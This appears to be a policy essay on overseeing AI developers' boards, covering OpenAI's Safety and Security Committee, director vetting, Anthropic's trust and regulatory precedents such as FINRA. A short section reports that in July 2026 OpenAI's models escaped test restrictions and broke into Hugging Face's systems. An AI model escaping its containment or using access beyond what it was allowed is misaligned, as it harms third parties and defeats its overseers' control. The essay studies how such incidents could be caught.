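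The committee originally included people who worked on safety full-time. When OpenAI (2024) set it up, its members were four directors, including Sam Altman, and five of the company's technical and policy experts, such as the heads of alignment science and security. OpenAI also retained outside advisers, including two former government officials. That September Altman left and the SSC became a committee of outside directors, with Kolter as chair. The change made the committee much more independent of management, but it seems to have removed every member whose day job was at OpenAI.

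The best evidence that the SSC has any effect is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the transcript. Kolter said that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that its requests for information before its final review had delayed models on many other occasions. He also said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

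This record is better than most sceptics would have predicted. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that a power to stop an AI system is only "a claim" until someone has used or tested it. They also say that the number of stops matters less than the number of decisions that changed after a challenge. The SSC's requests for information may have changed several decisions, but OpenAI has not published which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything expensive.

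Rosenbacke and colleagues list four things people need to control an AI developer: information, authority, independence and time. The SSC clearly has authority, but its time is much more limited. Five directors each working 250 hours a year would put in 1,250 hours in total, including their other board work. That is about two-thirds of one full-time job.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called it unrealistic to expect part-time directors alone to oversee a company with thousands of employees, and asked for full-time staff and consulting experts. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain had still found no public sign of anyone dedicated to helping the nonprofit oversee the company. The OpenAI Foundation had made its first full-time hires in March, but they were for grantmaking and general operations, and the Foundation had no chief executive.

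OpenAI may have given the SSC help that outsiders cannot see. Its agreements with California and Delaware require the company to provide the nonprofit with reasonable staff and resources, under a contract that is not public. However, when a lawyer asked Bret Taylor at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to safety research, he indicated that it did not. He described it as a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The nonprofit can oversee safety without doing safety research, but Taylor, who chairs both boards, might have been expected to mention its oversight role.

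### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped the restrictions on an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The SSC's reviews before each release might not have caught the danger, because the main model involved was for internal use only. The committee's remit also covers development, but overseeing development is continuous work.

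There had been time for someone to intervene. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says one of its teams saw some of the misbehaviour in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp its significance. According to Not For Private Gain, on 27 June staff connected suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping them "was not required". OpenAI paused the tests in early July, then restarted them within days. On 20 July, it realised that its models were behind the attack on Hugging Face. A board that met eight times a year would have met about once between late May and 20 July.

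It is unclear whether the SSC knew any of this at the time. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune on 24 July that the company's review would have "oversight from our Safety and Security Committee" (*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026), but that statement covers only the investigation and not the two months before it. In its August account, OpenAI admits weaknesses in how staff escalated early warnings but does not mention the committee.

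In September, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Altman when the committee had learned of the breaches, what part it played in the investigation, and whether OpenAI had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. Blumenthal (2026) requested answers by 24 September, but no reply appears to be public. OpenAI must also publish an annual report on progress towards its mission. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the first report to explain the SSC's role and give figures for its resources. The restructuring was a year old in late October, but the report does not seem to have appeared by early December. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, California's attorney general is investigating the incident, and that investigation may make some of the answers public.

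Without those answers, it would be unfair to say that the SSC failed. If managers never told it about the warnings, directors who worked twice as many hours might have missed them too. If the SSC knew about them and let the tests continue, the problem was its judgement.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main policy for deciding whether a model is safe to release, may be better evidence of the committee's attention. The framework commits OpenAI to a review at least once a year, but Not For Private Gain found in September that OpenAI had not updated it since April 2025. It did not reflect the restructuring or the SSC's power to stop a release. It also set no safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities, although OpenAI had by then said that its next model, Astra, had such capabilities in hacking. OpenAI had announced in August that it would update the framework. A part-time committee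 could have noticed in an afternoon that the policy was overdue, and perhaps did, but keeping track of such things is a job for the committee's staff.

### Full-time directors, staff or fewer other jobs

After the break-in, OpenAI's first visible change to the committee was to add another part-time member, Paul Christiano. The OpenAI Foundation said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", a reason that concerns expertise and outlook more than hours. Christiano thinks that in the six months after AI fully automates AI research, the field could make more algorithmic progress than in nearly a decade. A typical board would meet about four times in those six months.

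A full-time director could follow development between meetings, read the original test results and talk to the people who ran the tests. She would also have no other employer to create conflicts of interest. She could still count as independent under American stock exchange rules, which make an exception for pay for board service. But the risk of capture would be greater, because she would depend on the developer for her whole income and deal with its managers every day. She might also begin making the managers' decisions, leaving nobody to oversee her.

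Full-time service does not guarantee good oversight either. Marcel Ospel was the full-time chair of the Swiss bank UBS when it lost tens of billions of dollars on American mortgages in 2007 and 2008. He had previously been its chief executive, so the case may be better evidence about a chair's independence than about the hours a chair works.

Requiring every expert to serve full-time would also worsen the shortage of experts. Kolter would have to give up his university post and Christiano his government post, and many of the few senior researchers without ties to developers would presumably refuse. One compromise, based on Walker's advice for banks, is a chair who works most of the week and colleagues who work less. At OpenAI, the obvious candidate for the longer hours is the chair of the SSC, whom the California agreement already keeps off the company's own board.

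Limits on directors' other posts are cheaper but would have to be tighter than the EU's to have much effect. A rule could bar anyone who runs another company full-time from a developer's safety committee. That would exclude Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora and was on the SSC when Kolter became chair, but not a professor or a retired general. Applying the same rule to the whole board would be harsh, since people who run large organisations know things that full-time directors may not.

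Dedicated staff look like the best first step. Three people each working 1,800 hours a year would give the SSC more than four times the hours of its five directors, at a very small cost relative to OpenAI's budget. Like expert advisers, they would have to report to the committee rather than to managers, and they would need direct access to incident reports. A staff member who saw the May warning could have phoned Kolter about it, whereas a full-time director without that access might have learned of it from the newspapers.

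Staff would matter even more when the committee has to investigate the managers. In October, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to the SSC and two other bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they had followed the company's norms and that the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. This is only their account, and to check it the committee would need someone to interview employees and read internal messages. Without its own investigators, it would have to rely on the company that dismissed the researchers.

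The outside evaluators OpenAI is bringing in could do some of this work. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that will examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. They could save the SSC a great deal of time if they reported to it directly. But they would be a poor replacement for the committee's own staff, because they have their own research to publish and the committee cannot tell them what to look into next.

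Some decisions have to be made too quickly for any director to be involved. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive the most severe alerts about a model should pause its activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Directors can approve such a rule in advance and ask for proof that staff have practised it. The decision to restart can usually wait a day or two. After the pause in early July, even a part-time committee could have asked to approve the restart, provided someone had told it that the tests had stopped.

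## Should vetting test a director's commitment to the company's mission?

Vetting probably shouldn't try to measure how sincerely a candidate believes in an AI developer's mission, because nobody can measure that reliably. It can check whether she has money or business at stake, and how she behaved when acting on principle went against her own interests. The question arises because OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to pursue more than profit. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and Anthropic's is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Expertise doesn't guarantee commitment to such a mission, since a director who understands a safety case could still approve a dangerous model because it would earn billions.

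### What the missions require of directors

OpenAI's 2025 agreements with California and Delaware require the Group's directors to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. Not For Private Gain quotes the clause, which rules out shareholders' financial interests and "any other interest". The same rule covers everything members of the Safety and Security Committee do in that role. On other matters, the Group's directors weigh the mission against shareholders' interests, as at any public benefit corporation. The Foundation's directors owe their duties to the mission and the public at all times.

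Most OpenAI directors sit on both boards, so their duties can change within a day. If the Group's board discusses a new model in the morning and a data centre in the afternoon, a director must ignore profit when she decides whether the model is safe, but may consider it when she votes on the data centre. If the Foundation's board then meets to decide whether to replace one of the Group's directors, she must again consider only the mission. OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security", so it is unclear which decisions the strict duty covers. Not For Private Gain criticises the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying.

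The yearly training for directors on both boards should at least teach them which duty applies when, though it can't make them care about that duty. OpenAI has not confirmed that the training has taken place, but Not For Private Gain presumes it has.

The duty is also hard to enforce, because a director who thought about profit would be unlikely to say so. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule, mainly because of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. But careless people who cared only about the mission could have let the same thing happen. The coalition suggested earlier that the attorneys general should make the SSC record its reasons for every important decision, which is a better approach because an outsider can check a written reason more easily than a motive.

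According to Anthropic's share prospectus, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and its public purpose, rather than consider only the mission. A director who let profit outweigh a modest risk might therefore be doing her job. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation's directors for getting this balance wrong, so Anthropic depends more than OpenAI on choosing directors who will take the public purpose seriously.

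### How Anthropic's trust chooses directors

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust largely so that trustees could choose directors and hold them to the company's mission. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the trust's own lawyers, describes the trust as Anthropic's main innovation on the public benefit corporation form.

The trust holds a single special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. Its trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so they work mainly through the directors they choose and the advice they give. They don't have to predict how committed a candidate will be, because they can watch what she does as a director and replace her if necessary. They do not appear to have removed anyone so far.

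Existing trustees choose new trustees in consultation with Anthropic. Ben Bernanke joined Buddy Shah and Richard Fontaine as a trustee in July 2026, and Christopher Stubbs followed in October. The trust most recently chose Vas Narasimhan for the board, in April. It has published no test of commitment for directors, and its announcements mostly praise their experience.

Trustees can also lose their independence. Kahn reports that in August, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. A trustee who hoped for a job at the company would have a reason to choose directors whom its managers liked, though nothing suggests that this influenced Cuéllar's decisions.

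Critics have long doubted whether Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could survive a serious dispute. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 forum post, complained that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish it. The founders' position has since strengthened. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that its sale of shares to the public had closed, and the co-founders' company now has 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that this arrangement ends only once that company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

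In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety, and concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The trust could therefore probably protect a stubborn director from outside investors, but perhaps not from the founders and employees together.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's board of November 2023 is the best example so far of committed directors using their power. The nonprofit's board then controlled the company outright, and its duty was to the mission, not to investors. Four directors voted to dismiss Altman. Ilya Sutskever and Helen Toner both worked on AI and its risks. Tasha McCauley was chief executive of GeoSim Systems (MacLellan, 2023, *3 problems with the new OpenAI board*) and had advised a research centre on AI governance. The fourth was Adam D'Angelo of Quora.

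OpenAI's directors seem to have put the mission first. According to the staff's letter of protest, they told managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Most boards would find that unthinkable, but it was a reasonable reading of OpenAI's purpose, which concerns humanity rather than the company's survival.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not run the company without its staff and investors. Nearly all the staff signed a letter threatening to leave, and *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) also describes huge pressure from investors. Many employees had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, so they had at least a financial reason to want Altman back. Sutskever also signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman returned, and D'Angelo stayed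 on a new board with Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers.

Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* in 2024 that companies like OpenAI cannot reliably govern themselves under profit pressure, and that governments must regulate them. Toner also said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Taylor and Summers rejected their account and pointed to a review by the law firm WilmerHale. According to OpenAI's summary, the review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. It found that the directors had the authority to dismiss Altman but that his conduct did not require it, and that they had acted hastily and without hearing his side.

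Some outsiders thought the new board also had the wrong skills. One adviser on board appointments told MacLellan that OpenAI needed directors who knew more about AI, and another wanted more knowledge of law, cybersecurity and governance.

The four OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman would probably all have passed a test of commitment that day, though Sutskever would have failed it three days later. Such a test might have found people willing to act, but it would not have prepared them for what followed. Asking candidates how they would carry out an unpopular decision would have been more useful, including what evidence they would collect, whom they would tell first and who would run the company the next morning.

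OpenAI's SSC has since delayed models without any such crisis, although most of its members did not come from AI safety. Giving directors clear power over one kind of decision may therefore matter more than choosing unusually devoted directors. But the delays may have done OpenAI very little harm, while dismissing Altman nearly destroyed the company.

### Would a test help?

An expert who wants a release to go ahead can use her skill to help managers write a more convincing safety case. This risk is the main reason to care about commitment as well as competence, and it resembles Wishnick's worry about risk experts at banks.

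At OpenAI, weak commitment could also undo the nonprofit's control. Not For Private Gain argues that if directors on both boards are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to appoint and dismiss the Group's directors becomes "effectively meaningless". 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a November 2025 podcast with Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer and coalition member, discusses whether the SSC's members have the "intestinal fortitude" to block a model worth tens of billions of dollars. Whitmer also wonders whether the next director to serve only on the Foundation's board will be a real safety expert or a "shill". The Foundation's choice of Paul Christiano, who has publicly criticised OpenAI, is encouraging on that point.

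Directors who resist commercial pressure have some protection. Shareholders other than the OpenAI Foundation can help to remove an OpenAI Group director, but only with two-thirds of the votes, and they can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The Foundation held 26% of the shares after the restructuring, so a motion without its support would have needed about nine-tenths of the other shares.

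But candidates can fake commitment. They will all say they support the mission, and many will believe it because they have never had to choose between it and a large amount of money. The ECB admits that independence of mind shows mainly once a director is in the job, and commitment is probably even harder to observe in advance.

The missions are also too vague to judge a director's answers against. One director might want to release a model quickly because it could help cure diseases, and another might want to delay it because it could escape control. Both could say they were acting for the benefit of humanity, as Altman and the directors who dismissed him presumably would have.

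OpenAI's charter includes a more specific commitment to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. An interviewer could ask a candidate what evidence would persuade her that this had happened, and what she would do if the chief executive disagreed. If she couldn't imagine any such evidence, the interviewer would have reason to doubt her commitment to the mission. A clever candidate could answer insincerely, but she would still have given an answer that others could quote later.

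A more serious danger is that a loyalty test would select people who agree with the company. Managers tend to think their own strategy is the best way to serve the mission. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company plans to use AI to improve its own successors and will lose to its rivals otherwise. A candidate who thought this plan was incompatible with responsible AI development might be more committed to the mission than anyone on the board, but she could easily fail a loyalty test. Loyalty to a mission can also turn into loyalty to a person. In 2023, one adviser told MacLellan that OpenAI's new board had to communicate its "unequivocal support for Sam Altman", whom it was supposed to oversee.

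### What could stand in for commitment

Vetters could instead look at things that tend to go with commitment and that they can check.

| Proxy | What to check | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Past conduct | Whether the candidate has given up money, a job or a project on principle | Few people have faced such a choice |
| Financial interests | Shares, pay and investments that depend on the developer's success | Having no stake doesn't make someone care, and interests change |
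| Business ties | Whether her main employer buys from, supplies or competes with the developer | Some people vote against their own interests |
| Public commitments | What she has written, said or signed | Words cost little |

Past conduct is probably the best of the four, because it is hard to fake. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let former staff keep their shares. Someone with that record has shown that money does not easily sway him, though not that he would be a good director. A plant manager who once shut down a profitable production line over a safety fault would offer similar evidence. But requiring such a record would exclude nearly everyone, so vetters should count it in a candidate's favour without demanding it.

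Public pledges are the weakest evidence that a director is committed to the mission. In 2023 Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis all signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and their companies kept racing each other. A specific and awkward statement is stronger evidence. Christiano, for example, criticized the industry when he joined the Foundation's board, so he would find it embarrassing to approve everything afterward.

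Financial interests are easy to check, and Anthropic's trustees hold no shares in the company. But even a charity can have a financial interest in speed. The OpenAI Foundation will receive extra shares if the value of the Group's shares rises at least tenfold within 15 years of the restructuring, which implies a company worth about $5 trillion or more. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the SSC's decisions about releasing models. A director might approve a risky model out of a sincere wish for more money to cure diseases, without gaining anything personally.

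### Directors whose companies buy from OpenAI

The most specific complaint about OpenAI's recent appointments concerns business ties. Not For Private Gain objects that the two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, run companies that are OpenAI customers, significant enough for OpenAI to profile them on its website.

The coalition counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market among the ten who served before Christiano joined. Besides Vélez and Vince, they were:

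- Altman, who has invested in OpenAI's partners and suppliers, including the fusion company Helion Energy
- Taylor, whose company Sierra builds chatbots on OpenAI's models
- D'Angelo, whose company Quora is a major customer through its chatbot service, Poe
- Adebayo Ogunlesi, whose investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.

OpenAI can still say that it has a majority of independent directors, because Altman is the only director who works for the company and the Group's board decides which outside ties matter. Not For Private Gain rates this commitment as "potentially noncompliant" too. It has asked OpenAI to publish its standard for independence and say which directors meet it.

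The complaint is reasonable, but being a customer is a weaker conflict than owning shares. A bank that uses OpenAI's models may want the next one soon and at a low price, but it also has good reason to want a model that won't leak its clients' data or break into its systems. Vetting also shouldn't rely on ties alone. D'Angelo's Poe already used OpenAI's models in November 2023, and he still voted to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive.

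The size of the contract matters more than its existence. Vince has little to fear from annoying OpenAI's managers if BNY could switch to another developer within a month, but a great deal if it has rebuilt much of its business around OpenAI's models. OpenAI does not appear to have published what either company pays it. The ECB judges a candidate's ties to a bank's clients partly by the amount of money involved, and OpenAI could do the same and disclose the amounts. It could also keep executives of large customers off the SSC, where a conflict would do the most damage. That rule would not affect Vélez or Vince unless they joined the committee, but it might remove D'Angelo, who was still a member in November 2025.

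## Who should vet the directors?

AI developers' nominating committees should probably keep choosing directors, but a panel of outside experts should have about 30 days to object to anyone chosen for an expert seat. No existing body could serve as that panel. A federal regulator would answer to the President, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 suggests how a government might misuse the power to object. An industry-funded body would know more about AI but would depend on the companies whose directors it vetted.

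### Six possible vetters

| Vetter | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Legal power today | Main risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's nominating committee, with public disclosure | Knows the business, rarely AI safety | Weak, since it may favour managers' choices | Weeks | Full | Managers get a friendly "expert" |
| Federal regulator | Small teams with high turnover | From companies, but not from the President | Months | None | The government punishes a company |
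| State attorneys general | Must hire experts | From companies, but many face elections | Months | Some over OpenAI, little over the others | Political pressure |
| Industry-funded standards body | Potentially the best | Depends on who pays and appoints | Weeks | None without a law or the companies' consent | Leniency, or blocking a rival's director |
| Professional body | None exists for AI safety | Depends on its members | Years to set up | None | Keeping out dissenters |
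| Independent trust | Depends on the trustees | From investors, less so from founders | Varies | Full, if the company's charter grants it | Trustees favour people like themselves |

Before a candidate joins the board, the developer could publish which safety tests the candidate has designed or reviewed and which AI companies they have a stake in. This would make a weak choice by the nominating committee more embarrassing. But disclosure achieves little unless someone who objects can act on it, and outside shareholders have little say in who joins the boards of Anthropic or OpenAI.

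An independent trust is not necessarily quick, as the months-long vacancy on Anthropic's board shows.

Professional bodies do the vetting in some industries. The actuary who signs off an American insurer's reserves must meet standards set by the American Academy of Actuaries. Actuaries have had more than a century to agree on their methods and exams. AI safety researchers have no equivalent body, and a new one would first have to decide who belonged to the profession.

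### What each vetter would need from the law

State law governs company boards in the United States. Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, could therefore require them to submit director candidates to a vetter, unless they reincorporated elsewhere. A developer could also adopt vetting voluntarily by making the vetter's consent a qualification for directors in its charter or bylaws.

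Congress could override the states. Since 1940, for example, it has required at least 40% of most mutual funds' directors to be independent. But no federal agency has the power to vet AI developers' directors today, and none of the main bills appears to grant it.

State attorneys general have the most leverage over OpenAI, because a charity controls it and states supervise charities. But the California memorandum doesn't include a veto over directors, and OpenAI would have to agree to add one. California would also struggle to set rules for the boards of companies incorporated elsewhere. In 2018 it required listed companies based in the state to have women directors. A state court struck the law down in 2022 on equality grounds, without deciding whether California could make such rules for Delaware companies.

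A state could instead reward developers for meeting private standards. According to AI Frontiers, California's SB 813 would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the attorney general. The bill failed, but Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot in which its consumer-protection department may approve up to five such organisations. Their standards could include one for directors.

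A stock exchange could write a listing rule, which would need the SEC's approval. In 2024 a federal appeals court threw out Nasdaq's rule on disclosing board diversity because it had too little to do with the purposes of securities law. A rule meant to protect the public from dangerous AI, rather than investors from fraud, might fail for the same reason.

An industry-funded body can't bind a company that refuses to join unless a law makes membership compulsory. It could also face antitrust claims if Google and OpenAI helped to block a candidate for Anthropic's board. Congress would probably have to write a new law for AI. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, writes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to such bodies, which isn't quite right, since another agency oversees a similar body for futures traders.

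### FINRA tests managers, not outside directors

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that polices American brokerage firms. The firms fund it, and the SEC approves its rules and can review its decisions. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public has to join.

People who manage a firm's securities business must register with FINRA as "principals". The firm files a form covering the person's past jobs, criminal record, customer complaints and money troubles, and FINRA publishes much of this online. A general principal must then pass an exam with 150 scored multiple-choice questions, which lasts three hours and 45 minutes and has a pass mark of 70%. A firm can put an experienced broker in the job for 120 days before they pass, which lets it fill the role if someone leaves suddenly.

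FINRA requires principals to pass an exam, but a director counts as a principal only if they actively manage the securities business. An outside director who attends eight meetings a year doesn't take the exam, and neither do most directors of a bank that owns a brokerage. The requirement is therefore a precedent for testing an AI company's managers, as the NRC tests reactor operators, but not for testing the directors who oversee them.

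Hassabis models the funding and structure of his proposed AI standards body on FINRA's. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. He leaves the vetting of "key personnel" to the companies, but if lawmakers gave the body that job, its staff could tell whether a candidate knew how to question a test result, because they would have tested models from every leading developer.

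FINRA's record is less encouraging. Kahn reports that FINRA gained the power to label risky brokerages as "restricted" and didn't apply the label to any firm in the first year. A consulting firm that works on securities lawsuits thought at least 13 brokerages deserved it.

FINRA's public governors must outnumber those from the industry. Even so, Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes a worry about "composition drift", in which the public members' conflicts of interest gradually shift the board's priorities. An AI body would probably depend more on each member than FINRA does, since FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms. If six developers funded the AI body, losing one could cut its budget by a sixth, so it might hesitate to reject that company's chair.

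The Council on Foreign Relations piece recommends that only money from outside the industry fund the writing of the definition of a "safe" model. The same should apply to the definition of an AI safety expert. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) argues that self-regulatory bodies can play only a narrow role in AI. A self-regulatory body that only checked candidates against a definition someone else wrote would have a very narrow role.

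The Trump administration was considering an AI version of FINRA in July 2026 (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026), but the draft order had stalled by August (The Information, *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*), so the regulator may never exist.

### The Pentagon already approves some directors

American defence contractors with foreign owners offer a closer precedent, because there the government approves outside directors by name. A company needs a security clearance to do classified work. If a foreign owner could influence it, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, may insist on changes to its board:

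- If the foreign owner has a right to board seats but not control, at least one outside director must be a US citizen with a clearance, according to ISI Defense, which advises contractors.
- If the foreign owner has control, these outside directors must outnumber the owner's representatives. BAE Systems' American business works under an agreement of this kind.
- For the most sensitive work, the owner may have to hand most of its voting rights to approved Americans and give up its own seats.

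The foreign parent nominates each outside director, and DCSA approves or rejects them. Any earlier financial involvement with the companies disqualifies a candidate, as lawyers explain in a podcast by Holland & Knight (2024). They say each approved director both serves the company and protects national security. The directors must make sure that DCSA hears of any known attempt to break the agreement, according to DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities*. The parent normally can't remove a director without DCSA's consent.

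Many nominees had a background in national security, but in 2018 DCSA's predecessor said it would also look for other experience and start judging nominees in the context of the whole board, according to Crowell & Moring's *DSS Initiative to Adopt a More Holistic Evaluation of FOCI Boards* (2018).

This system avoids a fight over state law because the company agrees to the terms in return for its clearance. The government could offer AI developers classified contracts on similar terms. But a developer could decline and keep selling to everyone else. The approved directors' special duty would also be to protect secrets, not to stop a dangerous release. And this would let the Pentagon influence the boards of companies it buys from, which looks much riskier after its dispute with Anthropic.

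### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use the company's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Formal letters followed in March. Anthropic was the first American company to receive that label, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

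Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it a fair process. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and the only special factor the government still relied on was its distrust of the company.

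In September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in the other case. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, and it rejected the claims about free speech and fair process. The dissenting judge wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected it to agree, but the court had not decided by 20 November.

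The Pentagon has a reasonable argument about its own purchases. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but objected to the wider penalties, including a ban on defence contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

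This case is a serious warning about federal vetting of directors. DCSA, the agency that approves outside directors, had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of careful checks by specialists, while the disputed restrictions were already in place. The specialists' political superiors still called the company a danger.

A vetter could also punish a company more quietly. Lin relied heavily on officials' public statements, including their complaints about Anthropic's "arrogance". If an official instead rejected Anthropic's next three candidates for lacking "relevant experience", a judge would have far less evidence of the real reason. Kahn reports that the administration has already replaced its first choice to lead CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, because he had once worked at Anthropic. People who hoped to join a board might also avoid criticising the government.

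Making the regulator an independent agency would no longer do much to insulate it from the President. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not protect the FTC's commissioners from dismissal by the President, overturning a precedent from 1935. The Court left a narrow exception for the Federal Reserve, as the law firm Jones Day (2026) explains. An industry body would be only partly insulated, because the SEC or the Treasury would probably oversee it and the President can dismiss their leaders.

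Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, suggests copying the board that writes international accounting standards. Its members work full-time, have given up their ties to accounting firms and draw salaries from a foundation they don't control. A group of public regulators can veto appointments but has no say in the standards themselves. (Strictly, the veto covers the foundation's trustees, who then choose the board.)

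Gadinis wants such a body to set safety standards for auditors to check, but a panel that vets directors could work the same way. Officials could block a proposed member of the panel but not a candidate for a company's board. A hostile president would then have to change the whole panel to influence one company's board, which would be slower and easier to notice.

But a private panel would presumably have to give a government agency the chance to review its decision before it could block a director. In 2024 the appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had that chance.

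### One vacancy under three systems

Suppose a developer's only safety expert leaves the board on 1 March. By 1 April the nominating committee has chosen a university researcher to replace her, and on 15 May the board must decide whether to release a new model.

Under prior approval, she can't join until the vetter approves her. If vetting takes 113 days, the ECB's average in 2025, she joins on 23 July and misses the decision.

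Under a system of objections, the company notifies the vetter of a proposed director, who joins the board 30 days later unless the vetter objects. American law has a similar rule for troubled banks, which must notify their regulator before adding a director, usually 30 days ahead. The regulator has at most 90 days to object.

If the vetter can only remove directors after they're appointed, the new director starts on 1 April. American bank regulators have this power too, but they must prove serious misconduct, such as dishonesty or continuing disregard for the bank's safety, and not just that a director knows too little about the job. Removal is therefore a reasonable remedy for a director who lied about her shares, but a poor one for someone who can't follow a safety case.

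| | Approval first | Objection within 30 days | Removal afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| She joins the board | 23 July | 1 May | 1 April |
| She votes on the release on 15 May | No | Yes | Yes |
| The vetter learns on 20 April that she hid shares in a rival | She never joins | She never joins | She may vote before it can remove her |
| The vetter learns this in June | She never joins | It needs a power to remove her | It can start removing her |
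| A hostile vetter ignores the file | The seat stays empty | She joins on 1 May | She stays |

A right to object within 30 days looks like the best of the three for expert seats. It gives the vetter time to check a candidate's CV and investments, and perhaps to hold an interview about a safety case with planted flaws. It also prevents the vetter from blocking a candidate simply by not answering.

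A hostile vetter could still object to every candidate, so the law should allow objections on only a few specific grounds, such as false statements, undisclosed financial ties or a lack of the required experience. American bank regulators can also object to a director's "character", but in AI a vetter could use that ground to reject directors because the government distrusts their company, as the Pentagon distrusts Anthropic.

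The vetter should also have to defend its objection in court quickly. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an advocacy group's blueprint, proposes a suitable safeguard, though for emergency orders to halt dangerous AI work. Such an order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and would lapse later if the court failed to rule in time. An objection to a director could work the same way, with a two-week limit instead of 72 hours. Anthropic waited more than five months for Lin's final ruling, and few candidates would wait that long.
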